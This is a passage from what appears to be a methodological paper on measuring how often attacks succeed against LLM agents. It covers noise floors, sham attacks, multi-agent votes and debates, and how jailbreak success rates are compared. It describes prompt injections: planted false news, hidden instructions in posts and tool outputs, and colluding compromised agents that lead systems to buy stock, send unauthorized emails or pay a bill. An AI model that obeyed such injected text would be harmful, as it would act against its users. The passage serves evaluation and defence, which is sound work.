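The ceiling on the inert score gives a rough limit on how many of these flips noise could have caused. Suppose that each asset's chance of a "buy" was the same every day and equal to the share of "buy" decisions in its clean run, and likewise for "sell". An inert attack would then flip about 31% of eligible days to "buy" and 17% to "sell". False news flipped 21.8% to "sell" and hidden instructions flipped 29.8%, so noise can't account for all of those flips. Their rates for "buy", 19.1% and 24.0%, are below the ceiling. But for noise to produce all the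 "buy" flips from false news, the system would have to change its decision on about 23% of days between identical runs, twice the rate in *WatchPoint*, so noise probably explains only some of them. Noise would also favour the direction in which the system already leans on each asset, which is the pattern that the bell-curve example seemed to explain.

The problem is more serious for Qwen3, which bought on more than 80% of clean days in three of the four designs and which Na and colleagues did not rerun. For example, the attack described earlier had a conditional ASR of 40.4% for "buy" but a negative net change. An inert attack would produce about as many losses as flips, so a noise floor of roughly 13% would be enough to produce that rate. Nobody has measured Qwen3's noise floor in this system, so the 40.4% is weak evidence that the attack pushed decisions towards "buy".

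### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to repeat the runs and apply a rule. The table shows how four procedures would score two attacks in the 100-case example. One attack has no effect, and the other raises the unstable cases from 30% to 60%.

| Procedure | Runs per case | Eligible cases | Inert attack | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clean run, one attacked run | 2 | 85 | 12.4% | 24.7% |
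| Majority of three clean runs, majority of three attacked runs | 6 | 89 | 9.5% | 28.5% |
| Majority of five clean runs, majority of five attacked runs | 10 | 92 | 7.4% | 31.1% |
| Five clean runs that all miss the target, one attacked run | 6 | 58 | 4.3% | 8.6% |

Majority rules separate the two attacks better as the number of runs grows, but the improvement is slow. They also miss changes in a decision's probability when it stays below one half. An attack that raises the chance of a "buy" from 10% to 40% gives the adversary four times as many purchases, but with enough runs a majority rule would count none of them.

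Requiring every clean run to miss the target removes noise faster, but it excludes most of the unstable cases, which are often the easiest for an attack to flip. The attack success rate then covers only the system's steadiest decisions.

A tester can apply either rule to the attacked runs alone. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested personal-assistant agents on 120 cases and took the majority outcome of three trials. Across seven combinations of model and agent software, this took 2,520 runs and about 100,000 model calls. Every run contained an attack, so the repeats make the outcome under attack more reliable but don't measure what the agents do without an attack.

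Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a response as harmful only if the judge, a second language model, labelled it harmful ten times out of ten. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The requirement made no difference when the judge's temperature was zero, so the drop came from variation in the judge's verdicts and not from the model under attack. They describe rates from a single verdict as inflated, but requiring unanimity can bias the rate downward. In their example, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and three are borderline, with an even chance of either label. One verdict per response gives an ASR of 85% on average. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts gives almost exactly 70%, which is correct only if all three borderline responses are harmless.

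A sham attack, which has the same form as the real one but no adversarial content, estimates the inert score directly. It improves on a second clean run because inserting any text might change some decisions. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of whether error messages help models repair code, used shams that replaced the message with either a block that had the same layout but no content or a genuine-looking message from a different task. For the false-news attack, a tester could replace the same share of articles with real articles about an unrelated company.

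The sham requires one extra run per case and excludes no cases. Making it harmless is difficult, as the many rejected "irrelevant background" edits in *JevAdvBench* show. The subtraction also adds the sham's chance error to the result.

Medical researchers use similar methods. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on pain treatment trials, suggests measuring symptoms several times before treatment, or giving each patient both the treatment and the control at different times. Regression to the mean should then affect both conditions about equally, as it should when a sham and a real attack are compared on the same eligible cases.

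Fixing the list of eligible cases, as Na and colleagues did, takes no extra work. But it leaves out any day on which the first clean run happened to give the target, even if the system would usually do something else. It also keeps in every later comparison the days on which the system would usually give the target but happened not to in that first run.

Fresh runs matter most when a tester has searched for the best version of an attack, since the winning version's score is partly luck. In the adaptive experiment in *Decision Hijacking*, a program tried 24 further versions of each attack and kept whichever gave the adversary's action the highest reported probability. The average best score rose by 4.1 percentage points during the search, but by 3.5 points in fresh calls. In one case, the best version after 16 queries succeeded in all five fresh calls, while the version that replaced it by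 query 24, after scoring higher in the search, succeeded in only two. Fresh calls made up 10,200 of the experiment's 22,950 calls. They leave out no cases, but they correct only for luck in the search, so mistakes about which cases are eligible remain unless the clean runs are fresh too.

Instead of counting flips, a tester can estimate the probability of a given decision in each case, with and without the attack. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this for hints inserted into a model's reasoning, using 100 answers per question in each condition. For the model R1, the strongest hints lowered the chance that an answer included a particular item by a median of 88 percentage points over 50 questions. This method includes every case, so the tester doesn't have to decide which are eligible, but it required 10,000 answers for those 50 questions.

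Typed decision models report probabilities in a single call, which takes far less compute than repeated runs. But those probabilities aren't the *q*ᵢ in the formula. A model that gives "buy" 30% and "hold" 70% may choose "hold" every time. The original attack in *Decision Hijacking* raised the reported probability of the adversary's action by an average of 4.3 points, while Jev chose that action in only 1.8% of cases. The reported probability is still useful for showing how close a decision was.

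Repeating everything can be expensive. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that running each of its conditions three times would cost about $7,500. The researchers repeated all the baselines but ran 15 of the 24 modified conditions only once, and judged those against the variation between baseline runs. This assumes that the modification doesn't change how much the results vary. That assumption is riskier for an attack, because an attack that moves a firm "hold" close to a "buy" makes the decision less stable.

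### Rates from a few cases

Even without noise, a rate based on a few eligible cases is uncertain. The usual interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for small samples. For three flips out of three it runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which *JevAdvBench* uses for its noise floor, avoids this. For a rate *p* over *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

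The contrarian trader's rate for "buy" was 100% on Microsoft, over three eligible days, and 0% on Nvidia, over four. The Wilson intervals, 44% to 100% and 0% to 49%, overlap. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured models to abandon correct answers and found that the written reasoning was still correct 85.7% of the time when the answer first changed. That figure comes from 14 cases and has an interval of 60% to 96%.

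Denominators tend to be small when a system's baseline is extreme. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) planted instructions in scientific papers that language models then reviewed, and measured the attack's success on papers the models had first rated low. Some models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, had rated very few papers low, and the study warns that a few changed ratings can give those models extreme success rates.

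The Wilson formula also assumes that cases are independent. In *JevAdvBench*, reordering the evidence flipped 18 of 25 eligible questions, for which the formula gives an interval of 52% to 86%. But the questions come from only five scenarios. When *JevAdvBench* resampled whole scenarios instead of single questions, the interval was 33% to 100%. In *Decision Hijacking*, the original attack succeeded in 9 of 510 cases, which gives an interval of 0.9% to 3.3% if the cases are treated as independent. All nine successes involved a single goal, an emergency dispatch, out of the adversary's 30. An interval that allows for shared goals and contexts runs from 0% to 6.3%.

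## Experiments that follow a flip through steps and agents

### After the first flip

A tester can compare an attacked decision with a clean one only while both runs face the same situation. Suppose the trading system decides on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and an adversary plants a false story each day to make it buy. Without the attack, the system holds on all three days and never owns the stock. Under attack, it buys on Monday, holds on Tuesday because it already owns the stock, and sells on Wednesday because the price is falling.

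Both runs output "hold" on Tuesday, but the clean system was deciding whether to buy its first shares, while the attacked system was deciding whether to buy more. By Wednesday the attacked system is selling shares that the clean system never had.

One way around this is to replay each step from the clean history. On Tuesday morning the tester resets the system to the state it had in the clean run, without the stock, and adds only Tuesday's story. Suppose that, replayed like this, the system buys on Monday and Tuesday and holds on Wednesday. The same attack then has three different scores:

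| Way of counting | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step replayed from the clean history | "Buy" | "Buy" | "Hold" | 2 flips in 3 decisions |
| First flip only | "Buy" | Not counted | Not counted | 1 flip in 1 decision |
| Final outcome (does the system own the stock?) | "Buy" | "Hold" | "Sell" | 0 successes in 1 episode |

Replaying measures how easily an attack at one step changes a system that has behaved normally until then. It uses every step and keeps each pair comparable. But it describes only an adversary who attacks once, because an adversary who attacks repeatedly faces a system that the earlier attacks have already changed.

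Counting the first flip shows how often, and how soon, a persistent adversary first gets the target. The two runs share a history until a decision changes, so the comparison is fair up to that point. The flip rate still depends on the denominator. Suppose a tester runs 100 such weeks, all of them clean holds. The attack causes a first flip in 20 weeks on Monday, in 12 of the remaining 80 on Tuesday and in 17 of the remaining 68 on Wednesday. Those 49 flips are 49% of the 100 weeks but only about 20% of the 248 decisions.

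Any changed decision can end the shared history, even a change that the adversary didn't want or that noise caused. If 5% of decisions change between identical runs, 14% of three-step episodes and 79% of thirty-step episodes will diverge without an attack.

The final outcome is the right measure for an adversary who needs the system to own the stock on Wednesday evening. It accounts for recoveries, which the other two methods ignore. It would not suit an adversary who only wanted to sell their own shares into Monday's purchase.

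### Lost reward, lost games and changed actions

In reinforcement learning, the final outcome of an episode is its total reward, and researchers who attacked game-playing agents often reported how much of it the agent lost. Lost reward is a net change, so very different attacks can have the same average. If an agent normally earns 100 points per episode, an attack that takes away 10 points in every episode and an attack that takes away all 100 in one episode out of ten both lower its average reward by 10 points.

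In two-player games, the adversary can be the opponent, and the usual score is how often it wins. This is an all-case target rate, because it includes games that an ordinary opponent would also have won. Pairing doesn't help much, because changing the opponent changes the game from the first few moves onward. Suppose an ordinary opponent wins 30% of games and an adversarial one wins 60%. Tian and Pearl's bounds imply that the adversarial opponent would win between 43% and 86% of the games that the ordinary one would not.

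Other researchers counted changed actions, which comes closest to counting flips, but many changed actions make no difference. A game character that turns left a fraction of a second late usually survives. The 2017 paper that proposed the enchanting attack also proposed attacking only at steps where the agent strongly prefers one action to another, since a mistake there is likely to be damaging. Those may also be the hardest actions to change, so an attack that changes many actions may have done so mostly at steps where the agent had only a weak preference.

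### Actions that an attack provably cannot change

Failing to flip a decision doesn't prove that no permitted attack could. For some agents, certification methods supply that proof.

CROP, a 2021 method for reinforcement learning, deals with an adversary who slightly alters what the agent observes. The agent estimates the value of each action and takes the best one. CROP averages these estimates over many copies of the observation, each with random noise added. The averages change only gradually as the observation changes, so a large gap between the best action and the runner-up guarantees that a small alteration can't reverse their order. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two averaged values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the action is safe against any alteration smaller than

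*r* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*q*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*q*₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a bell curve and *r* is a distance between observations. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, *r* is about a quarter of σ.

A certified action is therefore unreachable for an adversary who stays within that limit. Suppose all 100 steps of a clean run are eligible, CROP certifies 70 of the actions, and the best known attack flips 12 of the others. The reachable share is then at least 12% and at most 30%, and attacks alone can establish only the lower bound.

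The guarantee covers the agent that uses the averaged values, and that agent may play worse than the original. The guarantee also requires a measure of distance between observations. Distance is easy to measure between images, but much harder to measure between a false news story and a true one.

Diverging histories also limit certificates, because a certificate for a state in the clean run doesn't cover the other states an attack can lead the agent to. To guarantee a minimum reward for the whole episode, one version of CROP searches the tree of action sequences that the adversary might be able to cause. Every uncertified step adds a branch, so the amount of computation grows quickly.

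COPA, a 2022 method, deals with an adversary who corrupts the records an agent learns from. It splits the recorded episodes into separate groups, trains one policy on each group and lets the policies vote on every action. A corrupted episode can change only one vote. If the winning action has 30 votes and the runner-up has 19, six corrupted episodes could change the result, but five couldn't, because the winner would still lead 25 to 24.

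### From a wrong choice to a harmful outcome

Wang and colleagues followed flips to the end of the task in two systems that combine the typed decision model Jev with a generative language model. In one of them, the tool router, the generative model breaks an office task into steps, Jev picks one of six tools for the next step, and the generative model fills in the details or refuses. The attack adds misleading text to the output of an earlier tool. Wang and colleagues count a violation only if the system makes an unauthorized change, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

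In the guardrail, the generative model proposes an order change or refund, and Jev decides whether to allow it, block it or pass it to a person. The attack changes only a note that Jev reads. Each system faced 150 tasks, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Tool router | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's decision flipped | 88 (58.67%) | 68 (45.33%) |
| Violations | 36 (24.00%) | 26 (17.33%) |
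| Violations per flip | 40.91% | 38.24% |
| Tasks completed correctly, clean | 141 (94.00%) | 147 (98.00%) |
| Tasks completed correctly, attacked | 104 (69.33%) | 121 (80.67%) |

The 58.67% and the 24.00% are shares of all 150 tasks, while the 40.91% is a share of the 88 flips. None of them is a conditional ASR over eligible decisions. Wang and colleagues report clean accuracy for whole tasks but not for Jev's routing decisions, so readers can't convert the 58.67% exactly into a conditional ASR.

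Accuracy in the tool router fell by 24.67 percentage points, or 37 tasks, although Jev's decision flipped in 88 tasks. At least 42 of those 88 must have been correct despite the flip, because 104 tasks were correct and only 62 had no flip. Wang and colleagues explain that the generative model chooses the details after Jev has picked a tool, and often refuses to supply unauthorized ones.

In one example, the next step should be to create a calendar event, but the added text leads Jev to choose the email tool. Jev made the wrong choice in all nine checks. In three replays of the whole task, the system failed the task every time but sent an unauthorized email only twice.

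Recovering from a flip takes extra tokens and time. The attack made the tool router's generative model use 31% more tokens and increased the time per task by half, so an adversary who wants to slow the service down benefits even from flips that cause no violation.

Wang and colleagues also tested three other attacks on each system. Across all four attacks on both systems, the success rates for Jev's decisions were 2.3 to 3.4 times the violation rates. Both measures ranked the attacks in the same order, so here measuring only the decisions, which takes less work, would have identified the most harmful attack but not how much harm it did.

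The drop in correct tasks equaled the number of violations in seven of these eight tests and was off by one in the other. Flips without a violation therefore had almost no net effect on the number of correct tasks. This is odd for the guardrail, because blocking a legitimate refund should leave the customer unpaid. The generative model can revise its proposal after a refusal, which might explain the result.

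The guardrail's violation rate also has a misleading denominator. In half of the 150 tasks, the adversary tries to get a legitimate action blocked, which breaks no policy even when it works. If all 26 violations came from the other 75 tasks, the rate for those tasks is 35%, twice the published figure.

### When one vote decides

In a group, the other agents can keep one agent's flipped decision from changing the group's decision. In the majority-vote design that Na and colleagues tested, the three analysts don't see each other's reports, so an attack on one can't influence the others.

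A vote is pivotal if changing it alone would change the result. Suppose the adversary controls one analyst completely and wants "buy":

| Honest analysts voting to buy | Clean decision | Decision with the compromised vote | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not "buy" | Not "buy" | Eligible but not reachable |
| One, and the third analyst would not have voted to buy | Not "buy" | "Buy" | Eligible and reachable |
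| One, and the third analyst would have voted to buy | "Buy" | "Buy" | Not eligible |
| Both | "Buy" | "Buy" | Not eligible |

When neither honest analyst wants to buy, the adversary would lose the vote two to one even with a very convincing story.

How often this happens depends on whether the analysts tend to agree. Suppose each of them votes to buy on 30% of days. One compromised analyst can then reach 37.5% of the eligible decisions if the analysts vote independently, but none if they always vote the same way. Adding independent analysts also lowers the reachable share, which falls to 22% with five.

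With GPT-4.1, false news flipped 44.2% of eligible days to "buy", about as many as was possible given the honest votes. For the target "sell", the same attack flipped two of 304 eligible days (0.7%). Hidden instructions in social-media posts flipped 1.6%, and the contrarian price analyst flipped 0.3%. The clean vote was almost never "sell", and probably few honest analysts voted that way, so the adversary had few "sell" votes to add to. All three attacks succeeded much more often in the centralized design, which has no vote.

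Na and colleagues devised a rough score for how much of an adversary's signal each design preserves. They assumed that a majority vote discards whatever a minority says, so they gave the voting design a score of zero. That score was nearly right for "sell" but badly wrong for "buy", as they acknowledge, because the honest analysts often disagreed about buying.

When Na and colleagues compromised two analysts, the success rate for "buy" rose to 68.7% in both the news and the social-media attacks. The figures are identical, possibly because both describe the same pair of compromised analysts. Two of the three votes are a majority, so an adversary who fully controlled them could force a "buy" on every eligible day. The attack still failed on 31.3% of those days because it tampers with what analysts read or with their instructions, and the analysts don't always respond by voting to buy.

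The success rate therefore depends largely on how the honest analysts vote when one analyst is compromised, but mainly on how reliably the attack controls the compromised analysts once there are two of them, which is a majority. Contrarian instructions give poor control because they don't tell an analyst to buy. With this attack, compromising a second analyst raised the success rate only from 9.5% to 12.9%.

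This design's portfolio results are an extreme case of an early purchase mattering more than later ones. The counts of eligible days imply that the clean vote was "hold" on more than nine days in ten. Without an attack, this design did 12.27 percentage points better than buying each asset at the start and keeping it, which was the best result of the four designs. False news aimed at "buy" reduced this lead to 0.27 points, and hidden instructions turned it into a deficit of 0.11 points.

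A likely explanation is that the clean system often stayed in cash while prices fell. Under attack, it would soon have bought each asset, and because the analysts hardly ever produced a majority for selling, it would then have followed the buy-and-hold strategy.

### Changing the answer without changing minds

Agents in a debate can influence each other as well as outvote each other. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents that answer the same question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. A separate model, the orchestrator, reads the final responses and gives the group's answer, but doesn't have to follow the majority.

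The attack compromised an agent by replacing its instructions. When three of the five agents colluded on the same wrong answer, the group's answer changed from correct to wrong on 28.30% of the tasks it had answered correctly in the clean run. This percentage is a conditional ASR for an untargeted attack. It is consistent with 15 flips in 53 eligible tasks, out of 100 in the test, which gives a Wilson interval of 18% to 42%.

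Liu and colleagues also counted how often honest agents who began with the right answer ended the debate with a wrong one. In the same test, only 3.26% of them did, the highest figure for any version of the attack. This rate is measured over agents rather than tasks, and a low value doesn't mean the group resisted. The adversary can win without persuading any of the honest agents if the orchestrator believes the three compromised ones.

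In one published debate, the agents were asked which film ranks first in worldwide box-office takings. Both honest agents correctly said *Avatar*, and the three colluding agents said *Avengers: Endgame*. The honest agents searched again and became unsure, but neither adopted the wrong answer. The orchestrator then chose *Avengers: Endgame*, citing the agreement of the three. A measure that records only switches from right to wrong has no obvious way to count the honest agents' loss of confidence, even though it may have helped the adversary.

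Three compromised agents out of five seldom win, though they would always win a simple vote, because the orchestrator also looks at the evidence. When the compromised agents worked independently on the same film question, all three ended up naming *Titanic*, but the orchestrator still answered *Avatar* because it judged their sources to be fabricated. Over all eligible tasks, independent agents flipped 11.32% of answers, while agents that sent different answers to different colleagues flipped 5.66%.

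Noise probably explains few of the 15 flips. Liu and colleagues also gave the three compromised agents other goals, such as reading a forbidden file or driving up costs. Those attacks changed the answer on only one or two eligible tasks (1.89% to 3.77%). They are a reasonable substitute for a sham attack, though they were not designed as one.

Control of the orchestrator matters more than the number of compromised agents. When the adversary controlled the orchestrator, the success rate was 100%, because the orchestrator could ignore the debate, much as the jailbroken risk manager could ignore the rest of the trading system. Attacks succeeded less often against stronger models. With three colluding agents, the rate was 28.30% when every agent ran on GPT-4o, 6.90% on GPT-5 and 3.28% on GPT-6 Astra. These percentages are consistent with 15 of 53, 4 of 58 and 2 of 61 eligible tasks, so the rate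 is also lower for the newer models when measured over all 100 tasks.

Debate can also spread a mistake when no agent is compromised. In one task, the user asked the system to update an address using a file. The file also contained a request, added by the adversary, to read an old bill with payment details. At first, two of the five agents proposed paying the bill. After one round of debate, all five proposed it, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent given the same task read the bill and paid nothing.

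For unauthorized actions like this, Liu and colleagues divide by all tasks and don't subtract the rate in the clean run. In the attack by three colluding agents, whose only goal was a wrong answer, the rate of unauthorized reads or writes was 49%. Without the clean rate, we can't tell how much of this the attack caused. An unauthorized action can also be trivial. On the film question, when the compromised agents worked independently, the orchestrator created a file to store its own analysis, which counted as an unauthorized write.

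### The best round and the extra turn

When a system runs for many rounds, the tester can also choose when to measure the attack's success. *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) simulates towns of up to 100 agents, one of which spreads false claims, for instance about which restaurant is best. The agents talk in pairs and store the answers they hear. The attack adds text that makes the false claim easier to retrieve from memory and more likely to be copied into the next answer.

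At each measurement, every agent answers five multiple-choice questions. The success rate for that round is the share of all answers that match the adversary's false claim, and the published ASR is the highest of these rates over 150 rounds.

Men and colleagues applied the same rule to towns with no attacker, which shows the effect of the maximum. In a town of 20 agents where anyone could talk to anyone, the ASR was 29.47% when almost none of the agents knew the right answers and 1.05% when almost all did. Agents without relevant knowledge have to guess, and some guesses match the false claim.

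Taking the maximum raises the match rate that guessing alone would produce. The percentages are consistent with 95 answers per measurement, or five questions for each of 19 agents. If every answer were a random choice among five options, 20% would match the false claim on average. The highest of 15 independent measurements, one every ten rounds, would average about 27%.

This baseline changes how some results should be read. In a star-shaped town, where every conversation goes through a central agent, an older attack had an ASR of 26.31% when almost nobody knew the right answers. The same town scored 25.26% without an attacker, a difference of one answer in 95. In the fully connected town where almost everyone knew the right answers, the new attack scored 98.94%, against 1.05% without an attacker, and no choice of round could explain that gap.

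The maximum rate is a good measure for an adversary who can watch the town and act when the most agents believe the claim. If the adversary needs them to believe it on a fixed date, the rate on that date is the better measure, because the agents may have changed their minds since the peak.

Allowing more turns similarly raises a rate if one success at any turn is enough. AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark of attacks that unfold over many turns, gives the adversary such repeated chances. If an attack has a 5% chance of working at each turn and the turns are independent, it works at least once in 64% of twenty-turn episodes. A clean agent with a 1% chance of taking the unwanted action at each turn would take it at least once in 18% of such episodes. The clean run therefore needs as many turns as the attacked run.

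More rounds of debate don't necessarily raise the attack success rate. Liu and colleagues ran their colluding attack with one, two and three rounds, and it flipped 28.30%, 26.92% and 33.33% of eligible tasks. These differences are well within the uncertainty for a sample of about 50 tasks. Because they counted only the group's final answer, a longer debate gave the compromised agents more chances to persuade the others, but each task was still scored only once.

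## Audits of comparisons: when two rates can be set side by side

Taking the best of 150 rounds raises a success rate without changing the attack or the system. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same kind of difference hidden in published comparisons of jailbreaks, attacks that get a language model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. They argue that readers can compare two rates if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate measures its own quantity accurately ("measurement validity"). The first condition rules out comparing two-year survival with three-year survival, for example, and the second rules out rates that rely on a faulty judge of success.

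### The best of many attempts

One case compares two jailbreaks on the Llama 2 13B chat model. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its answer, while GCG adds a computed string of characters to the request. The published success rates were 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. For generation exploitation, the researchers drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For GCG, they drew only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeds. GCG produces 500 strings during its search, so a closer comparison would use its best result from 392 of them.

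Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings themselves made models more vulnerable. For each of two Llama 2 models, they drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature.

This is possible because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the rest never do. The success rate is then 20% for both a single response and the best of 49. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the rate is still 20% for a single response but nearly 100% for the best of 49.

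Another study compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. It scored each jailbreak on the best of about 50 attempts but the unmodified requests on only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time, the best jailbreak 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. They used a different judge from the original study, so the five-point gap between this result and the best jailbreak's is only approximate.

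The number of clean attempts also determines which requests are eligible. At face value, these figures give the best jailbreak an adjusted net change of 57/69 (83%) with one clean attempt per request and 5/17 (29%) with 50.

*DecisionRobust* reports both kinds of rate. If input *i* has *K*ᵢ altered versions, and *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 when version *j* causes a wrong decision and 0 otherwise, then over the eligible inputs

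per-sample rate = Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ / (number of inputs),

per-candidate rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *K*ᵢ.

The per-candidate rate gives more weight to inputs that have more versions. Suppose one input has a single altered version, which succeeds, and another has nine, one of which succeeds. The per-sample rate is 100% and the per-candidate rate is 20%, but picking one version at random for each input would succeed 56% of the time.

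The two rates can rank systems differently. *DecisionRobust* planted instructions in the material that models read, using four wordings. On 57.2% of eligible inputs for the open model AutoTrust, and 45.9% for another open model, Bosun, at least one of the wordings flipped the decision. The average over the four wordings, which is roughly the per-candidate rate, was 26.5% for AutoTrust and 27.2% for Bosun. The wordings tended to succeed on the same inputs with Bosun and on different ones with AutoTrust, so an adversary who can try all four gains more against AutoTrust.

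### Harmless requests and unreliable judges

A jailbreak test is supposed to contain requests that a model should refuse, but one request in the study of 17 jailbreaks asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the study's political category with OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that clearly broke no rule. A model that answers the harmless requests gets a worse safety score, even though its answers break no rule. Conditioning on the clean run removes many of these requests, because a request is ineligible if the model answers it without a jailbreak.

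It doesn't remove errors by the judge, which is usually a second language model. If the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the failures, a true success rate α will on average appear as

measured rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Solving the equation shows that the rates differ because the judge makes different errors on each system. For the system that scores 60%, it counts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes. For the other, it counts 76% and 16%.

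A tester who knows these error rates can correct for them using α = (measured rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), which gives 50% for both systems. But estimating *t* and *f* requires hand-labelled responses from each system, and from each attack as well if the attacks produce different kinds of response. With few labels, the correction itself adds a sizeable error.

Real judges can disagree enough to reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak whose success rates were 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) checked automated verdicts against one author's labels and found that the judge overstated success by up to 213%, giving about three times the rate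 based on those labels.

Typed decision models avoid part of this problem, because a program can check which option the model returned. The tester still has to decide whether the attack was within the rules and whether the new decision is wrong.

### When a stricter criterion reverses a ranking

On the robot-arm tasks in *DecisionRobust*, an attack that replaces words flipped 80.8% of the decisions Jev had got right, and an attack that misspells them flipped 48.7%. After the benchmark's check that the right answer was unchanged, the rates fell to 3.8% for word replacement and 33.3% for misspelling. Among six models, Bosun had the lowest rate before the check (38.9%) and the second highest after it (22.5%).

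*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) applies a check of this kind to two attacks on Jev. JevOut, an earlier attack, inserts unmarked sentences into the record that Jev judges. These sentences may state new facts, in which case Jev might be right to change its decision. LEVER, which the paper proposes, adds at most ten comments in favor of a different reading of the record. The software marks these comments as external, and a separate language model rejects any that state a new fact about the case.

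Each attack ran on the items that Jev answered correctly just beforehand, which came to 221 for JevOut and 216 for LEVER. Another model then checked every success for new facts and other violations:

| Dataset | JevOut, successes | JevOut, after the check | LEVER, successes | LEVER, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 25 of 93 | 10 | 20 of 91 | 16 |
| MuSR (questions about long stories) | 40 of 67 | 2 | 44 of 67 | 40 |
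| SST-5 (ratings of reviews) | 60 of 61 | 12 | 11 of 58 | 9 |
| All | 125 of 221 (56.6%) | 24 (10.9%) | 75 of 216 (34.7%) | 65 (30.1%) |

JevOut's success rate is 22 points higher than LEVER's before the check and 19 points lower after it. The higher rate before the check comes almost entirely from SST-5, where the two attacks had different tasks. JevOut had to move Jev from one of five options to another, while LEVER had to move a numerical rating out of the correct range by a set margin. Without SST-5, the two rates are nearly the same before the check, at 40.6% for JevOut and 40.5% for LEVER, but fall to 7.5% and 35.4% after it. On MuSR, where both attacks started from identical inputs, LEVER's rate was higher even before the check.

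The definitions of success also differed. JevOut counted an attack as successful only when Jev chose the specific wrong option the attack was aiming for. LEVER counted any wrong decision that was past the boundary by at least a tenth of the scale. If every crossing counted, LEVER's rate before the check would be 44.9%.

A success that fails the check may still be harmful. If an invented fact leads Jev to approve something it shouldn't, the attack has worked, and an adversary who can plant such facts without being caught would count all 125 of JevOut's successes. The 10.9% measures only how often JevOut changes a decision when nothing in the added text could justify the change. JevOut was not designed to avoid new facts, and Wang, Chi and Jiang did not test a version that was, so it might do better under that rule than 10.9% suggests.

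### Close calls and firm decisions

Comparing two conditional ASRs can mislead even when both meet every requirement so far. Suppose every eligible decision is either a close call or firm, and each of two attacks flips 60% of close calls and 10% of firm decisions. One tester tries the first attack on a system where half the eligible decisions are close calls and gets a rate of 35%. Another tries the second attack on a system where only a tenth are close calls and gets 15%. The first attack appears more than twice as effective, although the two are equally strong.

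A different mix of close and firm decisions could change the attack's overall success rate a great deal on Jev and very little on gpt-6-luna, a model from OpenAI. *JevBreak* divided decisions into quarters by how far the leading answer was ahead in the clean run. On Jev, the attack's success rate fell from 62% in the quarter with the closest decisions to 21% in the quarter with the firmest. On gpt-6-luna, the rates in the four quarters were 89%, 88%, 92% and 84%.

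A tester can correct for the mix by computing the flip rate *c*ₖ in each group *k* and then averaging with the same weights *w*ₖ for both attacks:

reweighted rate = Σₖ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ.

If the weights assume that 30% of decisions are close calls, both attacks in the example score 25%. But the choice of weights can change which attack scores higher. Suppose one attack flips 60% of close calls and 10% of firm decisions, while a second flips 40% and 20%. With an even mix, the first scores 35% and the second 30%. If 10% of decisions are close calls, the first scores 15% and the second 22%. The weights should therefore match the mix expected in use. If that mix is unknown, a paper should report the rate for each group.

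Reweighting also magnifies the error in small groups. A flip rate of 60% based on five close calls has a standard error of 22 points, and giving that group half the weight contributes 11 points of standard error to the result. A group with no cases has no rate to reweight. The method also needs a measure of closeness that means the same thing on both systems, which may not be true of a reported probability such as 0.7.

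Correcting for how close decisions are to flipping makes sense when the difference in closeness comes from the cases rather than the systems. If two systems face the same cases and one system's decisions are closer to flipping, that weakness is part of what a robustness test should find, and reweighting would hide it.

### Matching the cases

A tester comparing attacks on a single system can give them all the same target and the same list of eligible cases. The attacks then rank in the same order whether the tester divides flips by eligible decisions or by all cases. The result applies only to that target, and the design doesn't work for an attack with no fixed target, such as the contrarian trader. Any luck in the clean run that produced the list also affects every attack.

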